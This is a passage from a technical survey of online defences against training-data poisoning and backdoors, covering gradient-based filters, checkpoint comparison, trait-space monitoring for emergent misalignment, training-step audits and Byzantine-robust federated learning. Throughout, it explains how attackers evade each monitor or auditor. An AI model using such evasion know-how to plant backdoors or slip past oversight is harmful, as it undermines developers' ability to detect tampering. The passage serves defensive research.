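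EPIC's main weakness is that it keeps groups of similar examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could evade it by making the effective images cluster together, though they expect this to be difficult for the attacks they studied. A simple backdoor may produce such a cluster even if the attacker doesn't intend it. If 250 documents share a trigger and teach the same response, their gradients could well form a group, and EPIC would leave them in the data.

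### How widely a gradient spreads

GradSentry avoids comparing examples with one another. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, designed it for fine-tuning language models on untrusted data. It calculates each example's gradient only for the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token. This gradient is a matrix, and GradSentry keeps the first eighth of its rows and columns. It then calculates the 16 largest singular values σ, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions. Dividing each by their total gives shares p that add up to 1, and the score is their normalised entropy:

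$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \ln p_j$$

The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all are equal. For example, with four singular values, shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 would score about 0.51, and shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would score about 0.92. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because the model has to learn the trigger's response from them as well as the normal task. GradSentry draws a smooth curve of the distribution of scores in the dataset and sets the threshold at the lowest point between the clean and poisoned peaks. If there are no clear peaks, it uses 0.7.

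The researchers tested GradSentry against four types of trigger on four question-answering datasets, using a model with 7 billion parameters and poisoning 10% of the examples. It caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations and reduced the attack success rate to zero. It was less precise on WebQA, the smallest dataset, where over 40% of the flagged examples were clean. GradSentry took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example.

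Tests on entirely clean data matter more for an alarm. GradSentry wrongly flagged 10.6% of WebQA and between 0.06% and 0.58% of the other three datasets. GraCeFul, an earlier method that clusters gradients, flagged 47.5% of WebQA. GradSentry's lowest rate, 0.06%, is good enough for a filter, but it is 60 times the maximum acceptable for an alarm for scattered pretraining poison, which is one in 100,000.

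All the attacks added the same text to the answer, an invitation to click on a malicious link. The output layer's gradient is a sum with one term for each token, so a longer answer can spread the gradient over more directions. GradSentry may therefore be detecting the extra text as much as the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method, added ordinary sentences to the question, and put part of the correct answer before the link. GradSentry still caught every poisoned example, but this attack also kept the added text. A backdoor that replaces one short answer with another would be a harder test.

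### When a model reads each document once

GradSentry comes closest to online detection because it scores each example separately. But its threshold depends on the scores of the whole dataset. An operator could set the threshold on earlier data, but the best value varied from about 0.75 to 0.82 between datasets with the same model, and was about 0.70 for some other models. GradSentry also calculates every score before fine-tuning starts. The scores could differ if they were calculated during training, when the model is changing and may already have learned part of the backdoor.

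EPIC cannot work the same way on pretraining text, which has no class labels, and it needs several epochs before the poison becomes isolated. ABL, PIPD and Telltale also need repeated passes, because they use an example's loss after the model has trained on it.

In a single pass over the data, the program records only one loss for each document, just before the model trains on it. One measurement isn't enough to tell whether the loss would later fall quickly or slowly. A low loss may only mean that the text is simple or resembles earlier training text. Poisoned documents that share a trigger should become easier to predict as the model trains on more of them, but a monitor could detect this trend only if those documents were already grouped together.

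Even a full loss history would be misleading for some backdoors. Souly and colleagues trained models to produce random tokens after the trigger. If those tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, no model can reduce its average loss on them below ln 50,000, or about 10.8 per token. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.75 on ordinary text. A method that looks for unusually low loss would therefore miss these documents, even after the model had fully learned the backdoor.

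An operator could build a short history of the loss on some documents by running them through the model again later in training. Calculating the loss without updating the model takes about a third of the computation of a training step. Checking every document once more would add about a third to the run's computation, and checking one in ten would add about 3%. If 250 documents were poisoned, the one-in-ten check would include only about 25 of them.

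## Comparing the model with its own earlier checkpoints

Training programs regularly save checkpoints, so a monitor can run a new example through the current model and an older checkpoint at the same step and compare the outputs. The monitor therefore gets a second measurement without waiting until later in training. Doing this for every example increases training computation by about a third.

The comparison looks most promising against attackers who adapt their poison to the current model. In accumulative poisoning, for example, the attacker uses the current model's gradients to choose small changes to each image. The current model's outputs on these images may look ordinary. But the attacker did not choose the changes to suit an older checkpoint, which has different parameters, so the two models' outputs may differ more than they would on a clean image.

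### Memorization Discrepancy

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, call this difference Memorization Discrepancy. Write p^now for the probabilities that the current model gives to the classes for an example x, and p^old for those from a checkpoint k epochs earlier. The discrepancy is the divergence between the two, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

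$$\text{MD}(x) = \sum_{c} p^{\text{old}}_c \,\ln\frac{p^{\text{old}}_c}{p^{\text{now}}_c}$$

Suppose a classifier has three classes and the current model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 for both a clean and a poisoned image, so its output alone can't distinguish them. If the older checkpoint gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the clean image, the discrepancy is 0.31. If it gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for the poisoned one, the discrepancy is 1.62. The calculation doesn't use the label.

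Clean images also have a discrepancy, because the model has learned since the checkpoint, so the measure is useful only if poisoned images score clearly higher. Zhu and colleagues tested whether they do on CIFAR-10, using several kinds of image classifier that they first trained on clean data for 40 epochs. The table gives the average discrepancy for two of these classifiers.

| Epochs back | ResNet, clean | ResNet, poisoned | VGG-11, clean | VGG-11, poisoned |
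|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 28 | 0.73 | 4.02 | 1.98 | 3.65 |
| 36 | 2.46 | 4.10 | 5.70 | 14.54 |

With the ResNet, poisoned images scored as more suspicious than clean ones at every interval, and the gap was largest at 28 epochs. With VGG-11, an older design, clean images scored as more suspicious at 4 epochs and from 12 to 24 epochs. Zhu and colleagues describe the gap as generally growing with the interval, which is true of both models at long intervals. But their main CIFAR-10 experiments used the checkpoint from epoch 20, which was 20 epochs old when the attack began. With VGG-11, a checkpoint that old would have made clean images look slightly more suspicious than poisoned ones. An operator would need to test the interval on each new type of model, which requires some poisoned examples.

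A theorem in the same paper links the gap between poisoned and clean scores to how much the loss on clean data fell between the two models. Its proof assumes a proportional relationship instead of deriving one, and it compares poison made separately for each model, whereas the monitor runs the same example through both models. The case for the measure therefore depends on the experiments.

### Correcting suspicious images

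Zhu and colleagues use the measure to repair images, not to raise an alarm. Their method, Discrepancy-aware Sample Correction, calculates the discrepancy of each new image between the current model and one fixed checkpoint. If the score is above a threshold P, the program changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the image's label:

$$x \leftarrow x - \delta \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(x, y)\big)$$

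Here δ is the size of the change, and the gradient is with respect to the image's pixels instead of the model's parameters. The program then calculates the discrepancy again. It repeats the correction until the score falls to the threshold or it reaches a maximum number of steps. It never moves a pixel beyond a fixed distance from its original value. It then trains the model on the altered image.

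An earlier defence corrects every image in this way. That makes clean images too easy to classify, so the model learns less from them. Stopping at the threshold is meant to prevent this.

The threshold has to rise during training. The checkpoint stays fixed while the current model keeps learning, so the discrepancy of clean images grows too. Zhu and colleagues set the threshold for batch m to

$$P = \mu + \tau m$$

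and estimate μ and τ from clean data. For CIFAR-10 they used 0.5 and 0.02, which gives a threshold of 0.52 for the first batch and 0.72 for the eleventh. In one measurement on clean CIFAR-10 data, however, the average discrepancy rose from 0.29 to 0.78 over the same number of batches. If an operator set the threshold this way, the average clean image would soon exceed it.

The threshold also depends on the choice of checkpoint. When Zhu and colleagues switched to the checkpoint from epoch 30 but kept the threshold they had estimated for epoch 20, accuracy after the attack was 63.6%, compared with 76.8% with a new threshold.

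The next table compares the defences on CIFAR-10, starting from a model with 86.3% accuracy. The attacker sent the trigger batch as soon as the training loss passed a set limit. Passing that limit took one preparatory batch against the undefended model and three against the others.

| Defence | Accuracy after preparation | After the trigger batch | After 100 clean batches, no attack | Seconds per batch |
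|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 50.4% | 84.4% | 0.02 |
| Gradient clipping | 79.7% | 75.1% | 86.2% | 0.03 |
| Correcting every image | 80.1% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 0.37 |
| Discrepancy-aware correction | 81.2% | 77.3% | 84.7% | 0.32 |

Under attack, accuracy was 27 percentage points higher with the method than with no defence, and 25 points higher with gradient clipping. The method beat clipping by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10, 1.6 on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. When there was no attack, clipping was 1.5 points more accurate on CIFAR-10, and it was about 13 times faster. Most of the method's extra time goes into correcting images, so only measuring the discrepancy would be much faster.

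The attack in these tests was also short compared with the 1,000 preparatory steps that Pang and colleagues used. In a federated simulation with 500 preparatory steps, Zhu and colleagues used the discrepancy to decide which updates to clip. Accuracy after those steps was 79.8%, compared with 79.0% for ordinary clipping.

### Could the discrepancy raise an alarm?

Zhu and colleagues don't report standard detection error rates. Their closest figure to a false positive rate is from a test on 50 clean CIFAR-10 batches, in which 28% of images exceeded the threshold. For missed poison, they report the share of incoming examples that got past the defence, which was 12.5% at a low threshold, 37.5% at a medium one and 87.5% at a high one. All three are multiples of one eighth, so they may come from very few measurements.

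An operator can't use a test that flags 28% of clean images to decide which images to discard, but it might still work as an alarm if the operator counted the flags in each batch. A clean batch of 100 images would produce 28 flags on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so 50 flags would be almost five standard deviations above normal. This assumes that the rate of flags on clean images stays constant, which would require a threshold that follows the clean data more closely than the one in these experiments. New kinds of data could also raise the count, although when Zhu and colleagues ran house numbers through the CIFAR-10 models, the discrepancy grew less with the interval than it did for poison.

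An attacker who knows about the measure can try to keep the discrepancy low. Zhu and colleagues added this aim to the attack and gave it more weight in each successive test. The accuracy lost to the trigger batch fell from 30.0 points to 21.0, then 11.1, then 5.4, so an attacker who hides from the measure gives up much of the damage. However, the researchers ran these attacks only on the undefended model, and it is not clear whether the correction method would stop them. If it did not, accuracy would be 59.9% after the attack with the least emphasis on hiding and 74.9% after the one with the most. Both are lower than the 77.3% that remained when the defended model faced the ordinary attack.

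The measure also relies on the attacker adapting the poison to the current model. Someone who scatters 250 documents through a pretraining corpus does not adapt them to any particular checkpoint, so the current and older models should at first give similar outputs for them. The outputs would differ once the current model had begun to learn the backdoor, because the older one would not yet connect the trigger with gibberish. An alarm at that point would be almost too late to be useful. Zhu and colleagues did not test backdoors or language models, and they leave other kinds of poisoning to future work.

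### Tracking harmful change in a language model

A monitor can also measure how the model has changed, rather than examine individual training examples. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares each checkpoint with the model before fine-tuning to detect emergent misalignment. This occurs when fine-tuning on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

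The monitor uses the model's activations, the numbers that one of its middle layers produces for a given prompt. Before fine-tuning starts, the researchers find a direction in these activations for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they write five instructions that express it and five that express its opposite, and combine each instruction with the same 30 questions. They then subtract the average activation under the opposing instructions from the average under the instructions that express the trait, and scale the result to length one to get the direction d.

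Every ten training steps, the program runs 115 neutral prompts through the current checkpoint and averages the activations. With h̄_k for this average at checkpoint k and h̄_0 for the average before fine-tuning, the drift along a trait is

$$\Delta s = (\bar{h}_k - \bar{h}_0)\cdot d$$

For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, their average moves from (3, 1) to (2, 0.5), and the direction for harmlessness is (0.6, 0.8). The change is (−1, −0.5) and the drift is (−1 × 0.6) + (−0.5 × 0.8) = −1, so the model has moved away from harmlessness. The seven drifts form a short profile of each checkpoint. Measuring them takes much less time than questioning the model and grading its replies, because the model doesn't have to write any answers.

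Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2). They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. In 48 runs on four datasets, a single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation in the final profiles. Movement along this axis was mainly a drop in harmlessness and helpfulness and a rise in power-seeking. The seven directions overlap, which could inflate the 78.6% figure, but one axis still dominated after the researchers corrected for the overlap.

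Position on this axis was not enough to identify harmful change. Two Llama runs ended at almost the same point, but one model gave misaligned answers to 4.0% of test questions and the other to 29.2%. The researchers therefore trained a random forest for each of the four models to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from all seven drifts. The monitor flags a checkpoint when the estimate exceeds 6%.

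On three datasets not used in this calibration, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). A monitor that used only the main axis missed 18.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and one that used the training loss missed 47.0%. Monitors that used seven random directions missed 43.9% on average, so the choice of traits matters.

The alarms gave little advance notice. In the 24 runs where the model became dangerous and the monitor raised an alarm, the alarm came before the dangerous point in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in 4, so the median lead time was zero. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous. None came in the 12 runs that stayed safe, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate for safe runs could be as high as about one in five.

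Harmless fine-tuning also causes a lot of drift. Nghiem and colleagues trained each model once on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports and once on harmless answers to the same questions. Harmless training caused 72% as much drift as dangerous training in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen. An alarm based only on the amount of drift could easily have confused the two. The seven-trait monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

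These error rates apply only when the new run closely resembles the runs used for calibration. The table gives the results after various changes.

| Change since calibration | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New datasets only | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Reworded instructions for the traits | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| Training all parameters instead of using LoRA | About 22% | At most 2.6% |
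| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), calibrated on the smaller models | 0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion), calibrated on the smaller models | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion), recalibrated | 16.4% | 0% |

The monitor failed on the larger Qwen model, but it raised no alarms, so the run looked safe. An operator would have to recalibrate for each new model, and calibration requires deliberately fine-tuning that model on dangerous data. When the researchers left out most of the datasets that produced misalignment, the monitor missed 68.0% of dangerous checkpoints. For models that were misaligned before fine-tuning, even recalibration did not make the monitor reliable.

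Trait-space monitoring tracks harmful changes in the model, but it can't identify which training examples caused them or whether someone planted those examples. A developer who accidentally fine-tuned on bad medical advice would get the same alarm as one whose data an attacker had poisoned. In the main tests, the datasets that made models dangerous consisted entirely of bad advice, so the results don't show how the monitor would respond to a few bad examples among thousands of clean ones.

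Backdoors are even harder to detect, because the 115 neutral prompts would not contain the trigger. Nghiem and colleagues say their tests do not support claims about deliberately hidden backdoors. The monitor could be a useful addition when fine-tuning on data from uncertain sources, as long as the operator does not treat a lack of alerts as evidence that the data is clean.

### When the trainer is the suspect

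Memorization Discrepancy and trait-space monitoring both rely on the person running the training to look for problems, but sometimes that person is the attacker. An employee could report training on an approved batch while using a poisoned one. An outside auditor can check by repeating the update from the previous checkpoint with the approved batch and comparing the results.

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, describe such a check, called Proof-of-Training-Steps. The trainer gives the auditor the new parameters and the full recipe for the step, including the batch, the learning rate and the random seeds. The auditor already has the checkpoint from before the step and applies the declared recipe to it. If W denotes the parameters of the layers under comparison, the auditor accepts the step when

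$$\lVert W^{\text{auditor}}_{t+1} - W^{\text{trainer}}_{t+1} \rVert_2 < \epsilon$$

where the left-hand side is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters.

For example, suppose the model is y = θx, θ is 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the trainer declares a batch of four clean examples, (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (2, 4). The average gradient is −4.5, so the auditor expects θ to become 1.45. If the trainer secretly replaced the last example with (2, −5), the average gradient would be zero and the submitted θ would still be 1, so the difference of 0.45 would reveal the substitution. But if the trainer declared the poisoned example, the auditor would also get 1, and the step would pass.

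To save time, the auditor recalculates only the last layers, starting with the output layer. The auditor can find that layer's gradient by running the batch through the previous checkpoint, without calculating gradients for the earlier layers. In the experiments, this made verification up to three times faster than training. The shortcut works well for only one step at a time. Over several steps, the trainer's earlier layers change while the auditor's stay fixed, so even an honest trainer's results start to differ from the auditor's.

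Seddik and colleagues tested the check on four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The simulated trainer planted backdoors that made the model refuse legitimate requests or comply with harmful ones. For three of the models, comparing the output layer alone revealed the deception when 10% of the batch was poisoned, the lowest share tested. For Llama 3.2, this comparison revealed it only at 50%, although comparing a few more layers helped. The check also worked when the trainer secretly ran up to three poisoned steps before the reported one, because the extra steps moved the parameters much further.

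The results compare how far a dishonest trainer's parameters and an honest trainer's parameters lay from the auditor's, but they do not include false-alarm rates. The auditor sets ε from the distances between repeated honest runs, and this choice determines how often honest steps fail. For example, if 99% of honest steps stay below ε, there would still be a false alarm every 100 steps on average. Reducing false alarms would require a higher ε, which might let small substitutions pass.

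The check requires the auditor to use the same hardware as the trainer, since different processors round numbers differently. It is a poor fit for LoRA, which usually leaves the output layer unchanged. Seddik and colleagues tested the check only on fine-tuning, so it is uncertain how well it would work for pretraining.

### Checking one update in a hundred

Checking every step adds at least a third to the compute needed for training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces this by replaying about 1% of updates, chosen at random. The method is mainly meant to let other researchers confirm that a model was trained only on the data its developers declared, and not, for example, on test answers.

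During training, a recording program writes a signed entry for every update. The entry contains short fingerprints of the data, the parameters and the optimizer's internal state, such as Adam's running averages. To fingerprint the parameters, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and condenses the results into a hash, a short code that changes if its input changes. Each entry depends on the one before it, so the trainer can't change an old entry without creating a mismatch with the entries that follow.

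The program replays some updates by repeating them with the declared data and comparing the results with the recorded ones. It decides whether to replay an update only after recording its result, so the trainer can't cheat only on updates that won't be checked. An outside verifier can later check the finished record without repeating the training.

The chance of detection depends on how many updates are false. Training on undeclared data normally changes the optimizer's running averages, and a replay compares these exactly. If the trainer makes k such updates and the program replays each with probability 0.01, then

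$$\Pr[\text{all } k \text{ escape}] \le (1 - 0.01)^k$$

The guarantee is much weaker against a trainer who alters only the parameters, in a way chosen to leave the fingerprint unchanged. Liu and Sharma tried to build such an attack on a model with 100 million parameters, but the fingerprint still revealed every attempt shown in their plots.

If the trainer secretly replaces one document in each of 250 updates, the formula gives at most an 8% chance of escaping detection. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection for any amount of undeclared data large enough to count as meaningful poisoning, which seems fair for attacks spread evenly over the run. But Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Pythia with four fully poisoned batches, and four false updates would have up to a 96% chance of escaping. To catch at least one of them with 95% probability, the program would have to replay about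 53% of all updates. An auditor worried about such short attacks would do better to check every step, as Seddik and colleagues propose.

The overhead of recording is manageable, at least for academic projects. With recording, training a language model with 2 billion parameters across several graphics processors took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Set-ups with several processors suit the method best because the program can copy data while the processors exchange results, so the overhead could be higher on other set-ups. The guarantee holds only if the trainer cannot tamper with the recording program, which runs on the trainer's own machines. It also covers only the updates, so a backdoor already in the starting model could go unnoticed unless the verifier inspects that model.

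Training Witnesses can confirm that a trainer made no undeclared updates, but it can't detect poison in the declared data, because replaying a poisoned batch reproduces the same update. An attacker who posts poisoned comments on web pages doesn't have to deceive the auditor, because an honest developer will collect the comments and declare them with the rest of the data. The fingerprints show whether the training data included a particular text, but not whether an unfamiliar text is harmful.

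The record could still help once someone has found a poisoned document by other means. It contains fingerprints of short passages from every batch, so a verifier could look up each update that used the document. The developer would then know which checkpoints were saved before the model trained on the document and could consider rolling back to one of them.

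## Tracking contributors across rounds of distributed training

Online screening is most developed for distributed training, in which several machines share the work. In each round, a server receives one update from each machine, known as a worker (or a client in federated learning). The server therefore gets separate gradients without extra computation and can check them before it changes the model. It often receives only 10 to 25 updates per round, so one attacker contributes a far larger share of a round than one document does of a pretraining batch.

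The server can also link each update to the worker that sent it. A worker that takes part in 100 rounds supplies 100 measurements, and a bias too small to notice in any one of them may be obvious in their total.

### Methods that ignore the sender

Researchers call a worker Byzantine if it may send anything, because of a fault or an attack. Many defences replace the plain average with a rule that gives little weight to extreme updates. One rule takes the median of each parameter, and another, Krum, selects the single update closest to most of the others. Both use only the current round's updates. In an attack from 2019, Byzantine workers evade these rules by agreeing on a shift small enough to fit within the normal variation between honest updates. The shift does little harm in one round, but the harm accumulates over many rounds.

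Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) prove in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that this weakness affects every method that ignores who sent which update, meaning any method whose result would stay the same if the updates were shuffled among the workers in every round. This includes methods with no memory and methods that keep only past averages.

The proof assumes a smooth loss and n workers, of which at most a share δ are Byzantine. Honest gradients are correct on average and have independent noise with variance up to σ². The Byzantine workers can see everything the honest ones calculate, but the same workers are Byzantine throughout. If δn is at least 4(1 + ln t), there is a training problem on which any such method still has an expected error after t rounds of at least

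$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_t)] - f(x^*) \;\ge\; \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}\right)$$

Here x* is the best set of parameters, μ measures how sharply the loss curves around it, and Ω means the formula leaves out a constant factor. The number of rounds does not appear on the right-hand side, so longer training cannot remove the error.

The proof compares two situations in which the server receives the same mixture of updates. Suppose there are 100 workers, up to 24 of them Byzantine, and the model has one parameter x. In the first situation, every worker is honest, but a rare kind of example gives an unusual gradient. In each round, each worker has a 4% chance of sending x − 5 and otherwise sends x. The average gradient is x − 0.2, so the best value of x is 0.2. In the second situation, honest workers always send x, so the best value is 0, but about four Byzantine workers send x − 5 in each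 round. A rule that ignores who sent each update gives the same result in both situations, so it must be wrong in at least one.

A list of the workers who sent x − 5 would distinguish the two situations. In the first, nearly every worker sends it at least once in 100 rounds, since each has only a 1.7% chance of never doing so. In the second, at least 76 workers never send it.

The theorem shows only that such problems exist, and the error is small if few workers are Byzantine or the noise is low. The theorem also concerns the model's overall performance, and Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate problem.

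### How averaging exposes a constant bias

Suppose a Byzantine worker shifts one entry of its gradient by 0.3 standard deviations in every round. Over T rounds the shifts add up in proportion to T, but independent noise grows only in proportion to √T. The total shift relative to the noise is therefore

$$\frac{0.3\,\sigma T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}} = 0.3\sqrt{T}$$

This comes to 0.3 standard deviations after one round, 3 after 100 rounds and 6 after 400. If the noise is normally distributed, the delay formula from change-detection theory gives a minimum average delay of about 260 rounds at a rate of one false alarm per 130,000 rounds.

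Karimireddy and colleagues use this effect without keeping any record on the server. Each worker sends its momentum, a running average of its own gradients:

$$m_t = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\,m_{t-1}$$

With β = 0.9 this averages roughly the last 10 gradients, and with β = 0.99 roughly the last 100. The noise falls to 23% or 7% of its original size, respectively, but a constant bias stays the same, so a bias of 0.3 standard deviations of the original noise equals 1.3 or 4.2 standard deviations of the reduced noise. A Byzantine worker can still send any vector, but a harmful one is much harder to hide because the honest vectors lie closer together.

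The server uses a robust rule to combine the momentum vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues propose centred clipping, which limits how far each vector can pull the result away from the previous round's result. They prove that training with momentum and a suitable rule converges despite the attack, although their guarantee for centred clipping holds only when at most 10% of workers are Byzantine. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, of which 5 or 11 were Byzantine. Momentum generally helped every rule they tested, and centred clipping with momentum nearly matched the accuracy of training without attackers.

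Momentum limits the damage but doesn't identify the attacker or raise an alarm. The theory also assumes that every worker takes part in every round, but federated learning often uses only a sample of clients in each round. A client's momentum may be out of date by the time the server selects that client again.

### Excluding workers whose totals stray

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes SafeguardSGD, in which the server tracks each worker's gradients across rounds and uses this history to exclude workers. The server divides each gradient by the number of workers it still trusts, then adds up the results for each worker over a window of rounds. As a reference, it picks a worker whose total lies within a set distance of the totals of more than half of all workers. It excludes any worker whose total is more than twice that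 distance from the reference. This limit grows with the square root of the window length, as does the noise in honest workers' totals, so a worker with a constant bias eventually exceeds it.

The method uses a short window and a long one, and both reset to zero at fixed intervals because a total over the whole run reacts slowly when a worker changes its behaviour. Suppose the noise in one gradient entry has a standard deviation of 1, and the server allows a total to stray by four times the square root of the number of rounds. A worker behaves honestly for 10,000 rounds and then adds a bias of 0.3 per round. Without resets, the limit is 400 when the attack starts, and the bias takes about 1,400 rounds to exceed it. With a window of 400 rounds, the limit is 80, so detection takes 267 rounds if the attack starts with a new window, and at most about 530 otherwise.

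Allen-Zhu and colleagues also tried an earlier method that tracks workers over time but is guaranteed to work only on convex problems, where the loss has no misleading local minima. On their neural networks, a simple attack caused the method to exclude most of the honest workers, diverge or settle on a very poor model. They tested SafeguardSGD with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. Without the Byzantine workers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.7%.

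| What the four Byzantine workers send | Accuracy, best earlier method | Accuracy, SafeguardSGD | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared shift of 0.3 standard deviations | 33.4% | 91.8% | All |
| Their gradient with the sign reversed | 59.7% | 92.1% | All |
| Gradients from 1,000 steps earlier | 77.3% | 91.4% | None |
| Gradients from data with wrong labels | 91.7% | 92.4% | None |
| Reversed gradient, scaled by 0.6 to stay within the limits | 74.5% | 89.3% | None |
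| Reversed gradient, scaled by 0.7 | 33.4% | 92.1% | Between none and all four |

The 0.6 scaling comes from an attacker who knows the method. It kept all four workers below the limits but lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points. On CIFAR-100 the same attack was more harmful. Accuracy was 60%, compared with 68% under the shared shift.

The row on wrong labels is the most relevant to data poisoning, because in the other attacks the workers falsify the update itself. SafeguardSGD caught none of the workers with wrong labels. Accuracy did not fall, but a backdoor would probably not lower it either, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues did not test one.

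SafeguardSGD also excludes a worker only from the next round onward. Karimireddy and colleagues exploited this by having Byzantine workers behave normally and then send enormous random vectors, which immediately ruined the model. A separate limit on the size of each update, which Allen-Zhu and colleagues mention, would prevent this attack. Choosing the limits on the totals is harder, because the operator first has to run the training task on a worker known to be honest.

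### FedMAST

Two systems from 2026 track contributors to detect backdoors in federated learning. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) presents one of them, FedMAST. It measures 22 features of each client's update, including its size, its direction compared with other updates, how much of the change falls in each layer, and the shape of the distribution of its entries. Two of its three main scores measure how unusual these features are compared with the current round and with previously accepted updates. The third looks at features in pairs, because an attacker who makes one feature look normal may distort the other. The server normally rejects a client when at least two of the three scores are unusually high.

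Another score follows each client over time. As in GradSentry, it depends on how evenly an update spreads across its main directions. FedMAST calculates a signed score s for this at each appearance of a client and keeps a running average:

$$D_{\text{new}} = 0.7\,D_{\text{old}} + 0.3\,s$$

Keeping the sign lets random deviations cancel while a steady drift remains. The server can reject a client on this score alone, but only after the client has appeared five times.

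The main tests ran for 200 rounds on CIFAR-10, with 10 of 100 clients selected in each round. The table shows the shares of malicious and honest updates that FedMAST rejected, and the attack success rate over the last 100 rounds.

| Attack | Attackers per round | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain and Scale (enlarges the update) | 1 | 96.5% | 16.3% | 2.6% |
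| Neurotoxin (uses parameters that honest clients rarely change) | 1 | 100% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| BC-Layers (changes only the layers that matter most) | 1 | 100% | 15.4% | 1.0% |
| LGA (imitates the honest direction in each layer) | 3 | 92.3% | 23.8% | 1.6% |
| DBA (divides the trigger among attackers) | 4 | 100% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| 3DFed (coordinates attackers and uses decoys) | 3 | 100% | 9.8% | 1.2% |

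The LGA results give the clearest evidence for tracking clients over time. The three main scores each flagged less than 2% of LGA updates, while the drift score flagged 89%. In a separate comparison, the full system rejected 99.7% of malicious updates during the attack. When Subramanian and colleagues replaced the drift score with an unsigned score for each round, the share rejected fell to 34.6% and attack success rose from 1.2% to 22.7%.

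FedMAST filters updates well but would be unreliable as an alarm, because it rejected 13.5% of honest updates across the six attacks. At that rate, a round with ten honest clients would produce more than one false rejection on average. The drift score's threshold contributes to these errors, since it can flag up to 15% of the clients with enough appearances even if none is malicious. FedMAST added 9.1% to the running time.

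Subramanian and colleagues also designed an attack against their own system, FedMAST. The attacker trains local models to estimate what honest updates look like, weakens the changes in the most important layers, adds noise to the other layers, and turns the update partly towards the honest direction. FedMAST rejected all of these updates, and the attack success rate was 0.95%, compared with 26.2% with the best of the other defences. But the updates were not disguised very well, since each of the three main scores flagged at least 99.8% of them. LGA, which was not designed against FedMAST, evaded those scores far better. A harder test would combine LGA with an attempt to keep the drift score low. The researchers leave attacks on that score to future work.

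### Keeping suspicious rounds out of the history

A history of accepted updates is useful only if the attacker cannot fill it with poisoned ones. FedMAST therefore checks after each round whether the round was reliable. It treats a round as unreliable if, for example, the drift score flags any client, the updates split into two distinct groups, or the accepted updates lie further from the history than the rejected ones. In that case, the server combines the accepted updates with a median instead of an average and adds nothing to the history. Even after a reliable round, it adds only the accepted updates whose overall suspicion score is at or below the round's median.

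The main experiments do not test this rule, because they used a fixed history from 50 rounds without attackers. In one test without a stored history, the Constrain and Scale attack began in the first round. FedMAST accepted the malicious updates in the two warm-up rounds, when attack success reached about 20%, and then rejected all 98 later ones. Subramanian and colleagues report this test only for Constrain and Scale. In the main experiments, the score for the current round flagged 86.5% of that attack's updates but only 1.7% of LGA's, so LGA could be harder to keep out of a new history.

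The rule could also leave the history out of date. In the main experiments, between 56% and 100% of attack rounds counted as suspicious, and none of these would have added anything to a live history. During a long attack, honest updates would keep changing while the record of normal behaviour stayed the same.

### STAR-FL

*STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) compares each client mainly with its own past updates. It compresses the last layer of every update to two numbers, clusters the clients, and treats the cluster with the most similar updates as suspicious, since attackers share a goal and honest clients have varied data. It then compares each client's current update with a running average of that client's updates and looks for a small group with low similarity to their own averages. Tabassum and Wu describe removing clients that fail both checks, but their algorithm removes clients that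 fail either one.

Finally, the server counts the signs of the remaining updates for each parameter. If the clients largely disagree, it reverses the change to that parameter.

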